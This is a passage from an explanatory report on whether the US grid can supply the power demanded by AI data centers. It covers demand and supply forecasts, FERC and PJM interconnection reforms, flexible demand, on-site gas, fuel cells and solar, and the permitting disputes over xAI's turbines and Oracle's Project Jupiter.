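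If annual additions grow steadily from 21 to 84 GW, they total roughly 240 GW over the five years, far more than a reader might infer from a quick look at the headline numbers.

SemiAnalysis estimates the accredited capacity of about 40,000 generating units. It expects the grid to gain about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year after retirements, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. Gas plants will add less than 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027 because too few are far enough along in construction. Solar farms and batteries will each add more than 20 GW a year of maximum output, but much less accredited capacity. SemiAnalysis concludes that national headroom is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027.

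The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, also warned in its 2025 long-term assessment that 13 of the 23 areas it studies could run short of supply within ten years, according to SemiAnalysis.

| Estimate | Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley, December 2024 | Expected chip sales | Electricity used by all US data centers | 4.4 percent of US use in 2023, which could more than double in about five years |
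| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | Chip deliveries, company spending and data center records | Peak power of US AI data centers | 5 GW in 2025, over 50 GW by 2030 |
| NERC, 2025 | Supply and demand in each area | North American areas that could run short within ten years | 13 of 23 |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026, demand | Tracking of individual buildings, plus chip forecasts | Power demand of new US data centers of all kinds | 21 GW added in 2026, 84 GW added in 2030 |
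| SemiAnalysis, June 2026, supply | Tracking of individual power plants | Net new accredited capacity on the US grid | About 15 GW a year, rising to over 20 GW, with negative headroom by 2027 |
| PJM, July 2026 | Capacity auction | Accredited supply against the requirement in one region | 6.8 GW short in 2028/29 |

### From demand forecasts to a shortfall

None of these sources gives a national shortfall for 2030 in gigawatts, but their figures allow a rough estimate. SemiAnalysis's supply forecast implies 75 to 100 GW of new accredited capacity over five years. In PJM, each extra gigawatt of peak demand raises the accredited capacity requirement by a little over 0.9 GW, so it's reasonable to compare demand and accredited supply one for one.

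| Demand forecast | Data center growth to 2030 | Result with 75 to 100 GW of new grid supply |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI's 50 GW | 45 GW | 30 to 55 GW to spare |
| Epoch AI's test case of 100 GW | 95 GW | Between 5 GW to spare and 20 GW short |
| SemiAnalysis | About 240 GW | 140 to 165 GW short |

Each of these results is too favorable because it leaves no power for factories, electric cars or any other new demand. But the results also assume that the grid starts with no spare capacity. If other grid operators undercount their plants, as Boswall and colleagues say PJM does, the true position would be somewhat better.

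Estimates of the shortfall vary mainly because demand forecasts differ by almost 200 GW, while supply forecasts differ by only 25 GW. Part of the difference in demand comes from what is counted, since EPRI includes only AI and SemiAnalysis includes every kind of data center. But AI is driving most of the growth, so this can't fully explain a fivefold difference.

EPRI's forecast already looks too low. Epoch AI estimates 30 GW for AI chips worldwide at the end of 2025, and the American share of that is likely about three times EPRI's starting figure of 5 GW. However, EPRI described its 2030 figure as "more than" 50 GW, which leaves room for a higher number.

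The SemiAnalysis forecast implies building 84 GW of data centers in 2030, which would cost between $900 billion and $1 trillion at the $11 to 12 billion per gigawatt that Song and colleagues give for Virginia. The largest cloud companies' total investment in 2025 was a little over $370 billion, according to EPRI. Spending could grow that much, but only if AI revenue keeps rising quickly for several more years. A grid shortfall of tens of gigawatts in 2030 therefore seems more likely than either extreme.

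Such a shortfall wouldn't necessarily leave tens of gigawatts of data centers without electricity. SemiAnalysis defines it as the demand that the grid can't serve while keeping its reserves, and expects on-site plants to power well over half of new data centers from 2028. Its calculation also leaves out flexible demand, though it agrees that briefly reducing data centers' power use could free tens of gigawatts. PJM's shortfall, by contrast, is a gap in its reserves.

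A national total can also hide local shortages, because power lines limit how much spare power one area can import from another. PJM expects that in some emergencies in 2029/30, neither the Dominion zone in Virginia nor the ComEd zone in northern Illinois could import enough power to meet its reliability needs. ComEd's import limit has fallen by 68 percent since the previous auction, partly because of growing data center demand.

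## Whether grid connection rules can be made faster

Connection rules affect how soon a new power plant can sell electricity and how soon a data center can buy it. FERC began rewriting the rules for plants in 2023 and turned to data centers at the end of 2025. There is little sign yet that plants are connecting faster. The data center rules could save some campuses years, mainly by letting them connect before the utility finishes upgrading the grid, but most of those rules aren't in force yet.

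### Why power plants wait so long

Grid operators used to study most proposed power plants one at a time, in the order the requests arrived. Because applying cost little, developers filed speculative requests, and their later withdrawals helped push the median wait to 55 months by 2023.

Withdrawals do so much damage because of how operators assigned upgrade costs. Suppose three developers apply, one after another, to connect plants to the same line. The first plant fits within the line's spare capacity. The second would overload the line, so its developer has to pay $60 million to strengthen it. The third fits on the strengthened line, so its developer pays nothing. If the second developer then withdraws, the operator has to study the third plant again, and its developer may now owe the $60 million. That developer may withdraw too, which passes the bill to the next one. Developers further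 back in the queue can't be sure of their cost or connection date until those ahead of them have committed or withdrawn.

FERC's Order 2023, issued in July 2023, replaced this system with cluster studies. The grid operator collects requests during a fixed window, studies them as a group and divides the cost of upgrades according to how much each project contributes to the need for them. The operator has 150 days to finish the first study and can face penalties for missing the deadline. Developers must control 90 percent of the land for their project when they apply, and their deposits grow as the studies advance. A developer that withdraws after signing a connection agreement can be charged 20 percent of its assigned upgrade costs if the withdrawal harms other projects.

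Clusters reduce the number of restudies but do not eliminate them. Four similar plants sharing an $80 million upgrade owe $20 million each. If one leaves, the others owe about $27 million each, and if that drives out a second, the remaining two owe $40 million each. The deposits and penalties are meant to make doubtful projects withdraw before the operator divides the cost.

The windows also create a new kind of delay, because a developer who misses one has to wait for the next. The reactor company Oklo asked FERC to put its 750 MW project in Virginia back into PJM's current study cycle. FERC refused, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM’s interconnection study*. Oklo said missing the cycle would delay the project by at least 18 months.

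A June 2026 review of the reforms by Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy trade group, found significant progress on the rules but no evidence yet that operators were processing requests faster (Howland, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*, 2026). Operators are still working through requests from before the reforms took effect, so this doesn't prove the reforms have failed. On November 20, FERC approved a plan to speed up studies of the old queue at MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South. MISO said about 125 GW of plants and batteries would otherwise have faced delays (Howland, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*, 2026).

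### Whether the queue still holds up power plants

In PJM's territory, the grid connection queue is no longer what keeps many plants from being built. Projects with finished studies total 57 GW, more than eight times the region's July capacity shortfall, though their accredited capacity would be much lower. Developers have abandoned 24 GW of projects that had signed agreements. Permitting accounted for 29 percent of the changes to project milestones and supply chains for 23 percent, and a faster grid study wouldn't have fixed either problem. Those figures count changes rather than months of delay, so they don't show which problem caused the most delay.

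How much a faster study helps a project still waiting for one depends on what else the project needs. A large combined-cycle gas plant takes 36 to 48 months from turbine order to operation. Cutting the study from two years to one may save no time if the developer orders the turbine while the study is under way, but it could save a full year if lenders won't pay for the turbine until they know the connection cost. Solar farms probably gain more because their equipment arrives sooner, but they add little accredited capacity.

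PJM also has a fast track for plants of at least 250 MW that can be running within three years. It will take up to 10 requests a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). Ten plants of the minimum size would add 2.5 GW of capacity a year, though larger ones could add much more.

All this weakens the case that connection rules cause most of the delay, at least for power plants in PJM. The case is stronger for data centers, which until recently rarely had any option but full service at all hours.

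### The federal rules for data centers

In October 2025, the Energy Department directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads directly to the interstate grid. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, the proposal covered customers of 20 MW or more. Grid operators would study them together with new power plants, and the customers would pay for all the grid upgrades they caused. The directive alone changed nothing for data centers. State regulators opposed its request that FERC claim authority over the connections, and FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments.

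**December 2025.** FERC acted first on data centers that share a site with a power plant, an arrangement known as co-location. PJM's rules didn't explain clearly enough what service these sites could get or what they would pay. In its *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025), FERC told PJM to offer them new kinds of transmission service alongside its standard network service:

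| Service | What the data center gets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Interim non-firm service | An early connection, which becomes full network service once the upgrades are complete | Grid power during strained hours until then |
| Firm contract demand | Firm grid power up to a fixed limit | The right to draw more than the limit |
| Non-firm contract demand | Grid power when the system has room | Assurance of grid power in any given hour |

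Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* gives the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 900 MW of generation beside it. The data center could buy 100 MW of firm service, so the grid would need room for only a tenth of its demand. In return, it would install controls that keep it from drawing more. If a third of its generation failed, it would have to cut its demand by 300 MW rather than draw more from the grid.

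Interim service is probably the most valuable of these for a developer in a hurry. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* says that under the earlier rules, a large data center taking full network service would likely have had to wait for every necessary upgrade. Major grid work often takes five years or more, so connecting before that work is finished could save far more time than a quicker study.

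The order also protects other customers. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, an existing power plant can't withdraw its capacity from the grid to serve a neighboring data center until the upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and the plant's owner must pay for those upgrades. Utilities could previously subtract any amount of on-site generation from a customer's demand when calculating transmission charges. FERC later accepted a 50 MW threshold for this practice, according to National Law Review.

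PJM filed its proposed terms in February 2026. FERC ruled on them on June 18 in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) and required further revisions, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) describes. Six months after the original order, a data center still couldn't count on every detail of the new services.

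In June 2026, FERC ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify their large-load rules or propose better ones. The orders extend interim and flexible service beyond co-located sites, so an ordinary data center could also connect early if it accepted cuts to its power supply. White & Case notes that some operators' load studies now often take about nine months, compared with the 60 to 90 days FERC wants, and that delays grow as requests pile up.

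In return, developers would have to disclose similar requests elsewhere, meet stricter readiness tests as the study advanced, and guarantee a minimum contribution toward the cost of the grid. These obligations would give them a reason to drop duplicate requests and would protect other customers if the utility built a line for a data center that never opened.

None of this took effect in June. The operators had 60 days to respond and could request up to 90 more, which put the final deadline in mid-November. FERC also did not claim as much authority over load connections as the Energy Department had suggested. Utilities outside the six regions, including those in much of the Southeast, don't have to comply, though FERC left its national proceeding open. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would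 dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act.

In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan for handling data centers during a shortage of power plants. PJM's independent market monitor had already filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse large loads it couldn't serve reliably. FERC denied that complaint in March. According to RTO Insider, FERC reasoned that PJM must identify capacity shortfalls but isn't required to solve them.

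PJM then proposed to connect the loads but cut power to some of them early in an emergency. Power Magazine reported that the plan would apply to loads of 50 MW or more entering service after June 1, 2027. A data center could bring new capacity or have its needs covered through PJM's emergency power procurement, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. Otherwise PJM could cut the data center's power before using some of its usual emergency measures.

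Under the plan, PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for these loads from the 2029/30 capacity auction onward, according to Gayed (2026) in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*. That could have made the shortfall much smaller on paper, because PJM would no longer have promised them power at the peak.

According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), FERC objected that PJM would be choosing which retail customers to cut off, which is a matter for the states. FERC accepted PJM's 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such customers, which should both improve PJM's forecasts.

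FERC ordered PJM to offer non-firm service but rejected its plan to cut off data centers, and the difference seems to be consent. Under interim service, a utility requests early access to the grid on a customer's behalf and accepts the conditions, whereas the rejected plan would have imposed cuts on customers because the region had too few power plants. The rejection removed the immediate threat that data centers would be cut off first in a shortage. PJM still has to plan for their full demand, so the rejection doesn't solve the region's capacity problem.

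All six grid operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, 2026, according to Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*. PJM's is the most ambitious. It would assess plants and large loads in a single review, cutting the process from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Early screening would give developers a rough answer before they had to commit more money. Howland reported that the other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

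PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Even if FERC agreed and PJM immediately started a one-year study, the study would run until about March 2028. The plan can therefore do little for data centers due to open in 2027. Those that need major upgrades would still depend on interim service after the study ends.

Some data centers might even wait longer, because one year is much more than the 60 to 90 days that FERC considers reasonable for a load study. A customer near spare grid capacity may not benefit from joining a regional review. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the combined queue would slow both power plants and customer connections. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity customers. These customers benefit from quick connections, so the association has little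 reason to oppose a plan that would provide them. PJM's approach makes the most sense for a campus so large that the right upgrades depend on which new power plants will connect.

### Texas and the Southwest Power Pool

Texas can adopt several rules that federal law makes difficult for PJM, because the state controls retail service and most wholesale sales on its main grid. Senate Bill 6 applies to new loads of 75 MW or more. It requires developers to pay study fees, prove they control the site, and disclose duplicate requests. It also lets the grid operator order large loads that connect after 2025 to reduce their demand or switch to backup power in an emergency. PJM tried to get a similar power from FERC and failed.

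Texas connects power plants before grid upgrades are finished, a practice called "connect and manage". The owner loses some sales when the lines are full but starts earning years before the wider grid has room for the plant's full output. Non-firm service similarly lets data centers connect early if they accept less power when the lines are full.

ERCOT is also moving from individual load studies to group studies, starting with one called Batch Zero. Individual studies work badly when hundreds of gigawatts of requests compete for the same lines, because each new project can make earlier results obsolete. Batch Zero limits how much power projects may draw from the grid, so a campus that asked for 1 GW might start with less and draw the rest after upgrades.

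The new study method only works well if ERCOT can tell real projects from phantom ones. If ERCOT divided its spare capacity among both, the phantom projects would take room from data centers that already had chips on order. The state's audit could therefore affect speed as much as the study method.

The Southwest Power Pool offers a more limited shortcut, a 90-day study for large loads that pair with designated power plants, and FERC praised this process in its June orders, according to White & Case. The study can be quick because the new supply is close to the new demand, so there are fewer distant lines to check. But the developer still needs a plant to pair with, and a faster study doesn't shorten the wait for turbines, which can be three years. The process helps most when the plant already exists or can be built about as fast as the data center.

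It's too early to say whether either region's new rules have sped up construction. Data centers in Dallas connect much sooner than those in Virginia, but Texas's Senate Bill 6 dates only from 2025. Spare grid capacity and easier construction may explain more of the difference than the rules do.

### How much room flexible demand could create

The 76 GW estimate for flexible demand comes from Norris and colleagues at Duke University, in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regional power systems that together serve about 95 percent of the country's peak demand. They assumed that each system could supply as much power as its highest past demand in the same season. Then they added a constant new load and calculated how often that load would have to drop to keep total demand below the old peak.

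Suppose a region with a 100 GW peak adds 5 GW of new load. The new customers can run at full power whenever everyone else is using 95 GW or less. If other demand exceeds 95 GW for 55 hours a year, by 2 GW on average, the new customers give up 110 GWh, or about 0.25 percent of the 43,800 GWh they would use running at full power all year.

The Duke researchers found room for 98 GW of new load if it gave up 0.5 percent of its annual energy, compared with 76 GW at 0.25 percent and 126 GW at 1 percent. PJM's share of the 98 GW was 18 GW. PJM expects 30 GW of new demand by 2030, according to White & Case, so flexibility could in theory make room for more than half of it.

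The calculation leaves out the power lines within each region. A region may have several gigawatts to spare while the substation near a campus has none. This is a serious limitation for data centers because they cluster in places such as Northern Virginia. The Duke figures therefore show how much new demand the power plants might support, but not where it could connect.

The calculation also assumes the plants can meet the old peaks again without holding any reserve. SemiAnalysis's June 2026 modeling, which counts only accredited capacity, is less favorable.

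The Duke results allow an estimate of how much a shortage would matter. In Duke's method, starting 22 GW short has the same effect as adding another 22 GW of load, so connecting 76 GW would require the cuts that Duke calculated for 98 GW. If the 76 GW of new data centers absorbed all of those cuts, the data centers would lose about 0.64 percent of their energy, equal to 56 hours a year at full power. Starting 50 GW short would raise the loss to about 1.7 percent, or 145 hours.

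That is a rough national average, but it suggests that flexible demand would still be useful even if the shortage view is right about power plants. Flexible demand wouldn't cover the shortfall of 140 GW or more implied by SemiAnalysis's demand forecast. Severe weather is a bigger problem than the annual average implies. Duke's typical cuts last about two hours, which a battery can cover, while a winter storm can strain the grid for a day or more.

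Most AI companies should find it easy to accept such cuts. A data center that opens three months earlier gains a quarter of a year's computing. Cuts of 0.25 percent a year would take a century to cancel that gain, and cuts of 1.7 percent would take about 15 years. This comparison leaves out losses from stopping and restarting work, but connecting early would still be better even with a large allowance for them.

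The contracts are harder to arrange, especially for developers that lease their data centers to others. A company that runs its own data center can pause a training run or move other work elsewhere, but a developer usually can't control its tenants' computers and may have promised them power at all hours. It would need batteries, generators or new lease terms before accepting non-firm service. Lenders may also want the contract to limit how many hours the grid operator can cut power, because a promise of 22 hours gives them little protection if the contract allows 500.

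Many data centers already have enough diesel generators to leave the grid for a while. On July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers in PJM's territory switched to their own generators after a routine grid disturbance, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). That is equal to more than half of PJM's capacity shortfall, so data centers are physically able to reduce demand on the grid substantially.

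But nobody had planned the switch, and it affected voltage and frequency well beyond Virginia. PJM has since proposed rules that would make data centers stay connected through ordinary disturbances. Data centers would have to reduce demand gradually and on request to count as useful flexibility. Air-quality rules restrict how often emergency diesel generators can run, so batteries or slower computing are a better choice for regular cuts in demand.

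Non-firm transmission service doesn't necessarily reduce the number of power plants a region has to pay for. The grid operator can cut a data center's power when the lines are full, but the capacity auction may still count all of the data center's demand at the peak. PJM's rejected plan would have removed some of that demand from the auction. Customers can still volunteer for demand response, but without that commitment or a similar state program, a flexible data center could connect years earlier and still add its full load to PJM's capacity requirement.

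## Whether data centers can generate their own power

A company that can't get a grid connection in time can build a power plant beside its data center. On-site generation usually costs more than grid power, but it can start in about two years, while a full grid connection often takes four or five. For some of the largest projects, getting gas to the site and permission to use it is now harder than finding generators.

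Many companies plan to generate their own power only until they can connect to the grid. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) sets out a typical schedule. Gas generators and batteries start running the first buildings after about 24 months, the main grid transformer is installed by month 36, and grid power arrives between months 48 and 60. The company then keeps some of the generators as backup. A few companies never intend to connect. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta designed its Ohio campus to stay off PJM's grid permanently.

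### The main options

The cost figures below come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), which models gas turbines and solar but not engines or fuel cells.

| Option | Time to first power | Cost of electricity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | 18 to 24 months | 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for a 10 to 20 MW plant | Good with a few spare units |
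| Large combined-cycle gas plant | 36 to 48 months, or longer with a late place in the turbine line | Up to about 15 cents less than the smallest plants | One failure can remove much of the supply |
| Gas engines | Usually faster than large turbines | Roughly similar to small turbines | Good, because a site uses many small units |
| Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it | About three months for 50 MW, by the maker Bloom Energy's account | Higher purchase price than turbines, but they use less fuel | Good, for the same reason as engines |
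| Solar with batteries | About 24 months | 27 cents in West Texas, 21 to 61 cents at two other sites | Depends on the longest cloudy spell |

A plant that isn't connected to the grid needs its own backup, and smaller generating units reduce the spare capacity required. A 1 GW campus with 50 MW turbines needs 20 of them running, and two spares add 10 percent to its capacity. If it used two 500 MW units, a single spare would add 50 percent.

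Data centers traditionally aimed for "five nines", or power 99.999 percent of the time. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies now accept less, and that many of Meta's AI data centers aim for 99 percent and have no backup generators. A 99 percent target allows about 88 hours a year without full power. Leaving out the generators saves around $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion on a 1 GW campus. Newkirk and colleagues find that going from 90 to 99 percent is worth about 20 cents per kWh in extra computing. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent is worth only about 2 cents, which is too little to justify the extra batteries a solar site would need.

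AI training also puts an unusual strain on a small power system. Thousands of chips work in step, so demand can jump or fall within milliseconds, faster than a turbine can respond. Ghosh and colleagues simulated a gas-powered site and found that it could run reliably with batteries absorbing these swings. Operators have not yet shown this at gigawatt scale.

Solar power takes a lot of land. If panels in a sunny place average a quarter of their maximum output, a campus that uses 800 MW on average needs at least 3.2 GW of panels. At 4.17 acres per megawatt, the figure Newkirk and colleagues use, those panels would take up about 21 square miles. The campus would need more panels to get through cloudy weeks.

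### Whether there are enough turbines

Buyers now wait three to four years for a gas turbine, up from about 18 months, according to SemiAnalysis. In November 2026, Newkirk and colleagues cited waits of four to seven years for new turbines. These figures mostly describe new orders for larger machines, while small turbines take 18 to 24 months. Companies can also buy turbines from earlier buyers, and SemiAnalysis reports that far more of these are now offered for resale. The transformers that connect a generator to a high-voltage grid also take three to four years, but a plant that serves only its own campus can often do without them.

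SemiAnalysis forecasts that on-site plants will power well over half of new data centers from 2028. Its main reason is that utilities' dates for delivering power are unreliable. In its example, a utility promises 500 MW for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029. Utilities often pay no penalty for such delays. A developer with its own plant has more control over the schedule, and most of the on-site projects SemiAnalysis follows have requested start dates in 2027 or 2028.

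The deals that Microsoft and Google made in 2026 fit this forecast but cover only a small part of the capacity it predicts. SemiAnalysis's demand forecast implies that about 205 GW of data centers will open from 2028 to 2030, and half of that is just over 100 GW. At their present share of world production, American buyers would get only 40 to 80 GW of turbines by 2030, and utilities want those turbines too. Reaching 100 GW would therefore take tens of gigawatts from engines, fuel cells and solar, or a much larger American share of turbine sales.

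Some on-site power also comes from plants that already exist. SemiAnalysis lists about 2.9 GW of Texas data center projects beside operating power plants, including 1.2 GW for Amazon at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. These deals may get a data center running sooner, but they add no generating capacity to the region. On-site power will probably grow very quickly, but supplying half of all new data centers by 2028 looks optimistic if SemiAnalysis is also right about how many will open.

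### What an earlier start is worth

Newkirk and colleagues built a model to compare cheap power that arrives late with expensive power that arrives early. They add the value of computing lost during construction to the ordinary cost of electricity:

LCOE_adj = Σ [(C_cap,t + C_op,t + VLC_t) ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ Σ [E_t ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

LCOE_adj is the speed-adjusted cost per kWh. For each year t, C_cap and C_op are the capital and operating costs, and E is the electricity delivered. The discount rate r, 7 percent in the main case, makes later costs and electricity count for less. VLC, the value of lost compute, is the number of idle chips times their hourly rental price times the hours they sit idle.

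The price is $2.40 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU) used for AI. If 100,000 of them sit idle for a year, the loss is:

100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion

Running those GPUs takes roughly 0.92 billion kWh a year, including cooling. An extra 20 cents per kWh would add about $184 million a year, so a one-year delay costs as much as eleven years of that extra expense. Discounting future payments at 7 percent raises that to more than 20 years.

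The model compares four sources of power at 4,317 locations: the grid, gas turbines, and two designs for solar with batteries. The cheaper solar design keeps electricity as direct current, which panels produce and chips use, so it avoids much of the conversion equipment. This saves about 9 cents per kWh on average. Solar takes two years to build, gas about four, and a grid connection two and a half to five.

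Grid power is usually the cheapest option before adjusting for how soon each source can supply power. After that adjustment, direct-current solar with batteries is cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid in the other 15 percent. If gas power is available in three years, solar is cheapest in about 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

Those percentages are shares of locations on a map, and companies don't want to build in most of them. The model also leaves out differences in permitting time and assumes developers can get land without delay, which favors solar.

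The model's assumed grid delays are a bigger weakness. Because data on how long data centers wait are scarce, Newkirk and colleagues use the median time that power plants in each region took from request to operation. But power plants and data centers wait in separate queues with different rules, so the assumed delays can be too long or too short. The model assumes a three-year wait in Georgia, while Song and colleagues put the wait in Atlanta at five years. A data center in Virginia may wait seven years for full service, but one that accepts interim non-firm service might connect in two. In that case solar would be no faster, and grid power would usually be the better choice because it is cheaper.

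The cost of leaving a chip idle is also uncertain. The full rental price is a fair measure of the loss for a company that has already bought its chips. A company that can postpone the purchase loses only its profit, and it may get better chips for the same money. At the median location, solar and the grid cost the same when an idle GPU-hour costs $1.61. If the loss is only half the rental price, or $1.20, the grid is cheaper than solar in most places.

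Leading AI companies may lose much more than the rental price when a data center is delayed. The model's figure is about $16 billion a year for a 1 GW campus, while Jensen Huang's estimate of $10 billion a quarter comes to $40 billion a year. Huang's company sells the chips, so his estimate may be high, but companies' willingness to install expensive turbines suggests that they highly value the time saved.

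In the model, all on-site gas is slow to build. Ghosh and colleagues think gas generators and batteries can be running in about 24 months, which is also the model's build time for solar. If the build times were equal, only the cost of electricity would matter, and gas is cheaper than solar for large sites in most places. Solar's share would then fall well below 55 percent.

The model also leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, but this omission matters less. At the $1.2 billion per gigawatt reported for Virginia, upgrades for the 100,000-GPU site would cost about $160 million, less than the cost of leaving its chips idle for a month. The model is therefore strong evidence for paying more to start early, but much weaker evidence for using solar to do so.

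### Air permits and xAI's turbines

Gas plants that could emit more pollution face stricter air permitting. In areas that meet federal air standards, the Clean Air Act generally treats a new plant as a major source if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 100 tons for some types of plant. The developer of a major source has to install the best available pollution controls and show that the plant won't worsen air quality beyond allowed limits, a process that often takes a year or more.

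Smaller plants need a simpler state permit, so developers often promise to keep emissions just under 250 tons by adding pollution controls or running fewer hours. Regulators have to decide whether they can enforce that promise, and whether two small plants are really one large plant.

xAI started its turbines in Memphis without waiting for a permit. County officials treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without one. The Southern Environmental Law Center, representing the civil rights group NAACP, argued that together they were a major source and had needed a permit from the beginning. It gave notice of a lawsuit in June 2025. In July the county health department approved 15 turbines with a total of 247 MW, far less than the 422 MW that xAI had reportedly installed.

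xAI did much the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it installed turbines to power Colossus 2. Mississippi also let it run them as temporary equipment, and the NAACP challenged that site too. State regulators approved a permit for 41 turbines in March 2026. The disputes limited what xAI could run in Memphis, but they didn't keep Colossus 2 from becoming one of the two largest AI data centers in the country.

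Other companies may find it harder to run portable gas turbines without permits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued new standards for gas turbines in January 2026 and declined to exempt portable ones as "nonroad" engines, which weakened the legal case for operating them unpermitted. But the EPA helped developers by setting looser pollution limits for turbines that stay at a site for no more than two years.

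In another change, the EPA said in September 2025 that companies could build the parts of a project that emit nothing, such as foundations, before getting an air permit. It planned to write this into its regulations. If foundations take four months, a developer could save up to four months by building them during the review, but it would risk never getting the permit.

### Project Jupiter

Oracle's Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has gone much worse. The campus is for OpenAI and would draw 2.45 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). Its developers planned to run it entirely on gas and hoped to have power by the end of 2026.

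The developers applied for two separate gas plants, with limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, state officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Even at the requested limits, the two plants together would have emitted almost 500 tons, about twice the threshold for a single major source. One application listed 34 turbines of two models, depending on which the developers could buy.

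In March 2026 the state postponed its decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, after receiving about 7,155 comments. Oracle dropped the turbines in April and switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The switch made the air permit easier to defend, but the fuel cells still needed gas.

The gas was supposed to come through a new pipeline by August 15, 2026. The pipeline company, an Energy Transfer subsidiary, asked FERC for fast-track approval in January. In March, New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in April, FERC's staff objected because the state's historic preservation office hadn't signed off. The company didn't resolve the objection by the May deadline, so FERC began a full review. The company told FERC it had no workable route around the state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues then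 moved their estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029, while Oracle was still telling investors to expect it in the first half of 2027.

Project Jupiter had made little progress by November. New Mexico's land commissioner refused the pipeline's route again in July, citing the small revenue and environmental harm (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). Energy Transfer now expects the pipeline in February 2027. The New Mexico Supreme Court had also paused the air permit review but lifted the pause in September (Heatmap News, 2026, *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case*).

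Construction of the fuel cell plant still hadn't begun in October, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026). The next month, the state and the developers jointly asked to delay the permit hearing. Some campus buildings were already up but had no power, according to *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026).

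Oracle's alternatives also have problems. It could connect to the local utility, El Paso Electric, but county commissioners voted 5–0 to authorize a notice that this might breach the project's bond agreement with the county (Willis, 2026, *Doña Ana County commissioners authorize potential Project Jupiter breach notice*). Oracle is also considering trucking in gas at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to a Bloomberg report that Nexithon Technologies cites. It has reportedly done this for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City. The pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is a million British thermal units), while a truck carries only a few hundred. Trucks could supply the first buildings, but the full campus might need around a thousand deliveries a day.

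First power could still come before 2029. Fuel cells are quick to install, and full FERC approval might let the pipeline company go to court to take the land along its route. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that pipeline companies with FERC certificates can take even state-owned land this way. But the project needs both the air permit and the pipeline, and opponents can sue over either, so Energy Transfer's February date looks very optimistic.

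Early plans put the cost of the pipeline at $60 million (Bowling 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). A year of computing at a 2.45 GW campus would be worth roughly $39 billion at the rental prices that Newkirk and colleagues use. So Oracle would gladly pay many times the normal price for the pipeline, but it would still need the land and the permits. xAI had an easier time because its local regulators let it run turbines before it applied for permits.

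### Objections over pollution and gas prices

The fuel cells would keep Project Jupiter's nitrogen oxide emissions more than 90 percent below the limits requested for the turbines. They would reduce carbon dioxide emissions much less, because they still consume gas. D'Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, gives projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's total. Willis (2026), in *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits*, gives a later figure of 8.8 million.

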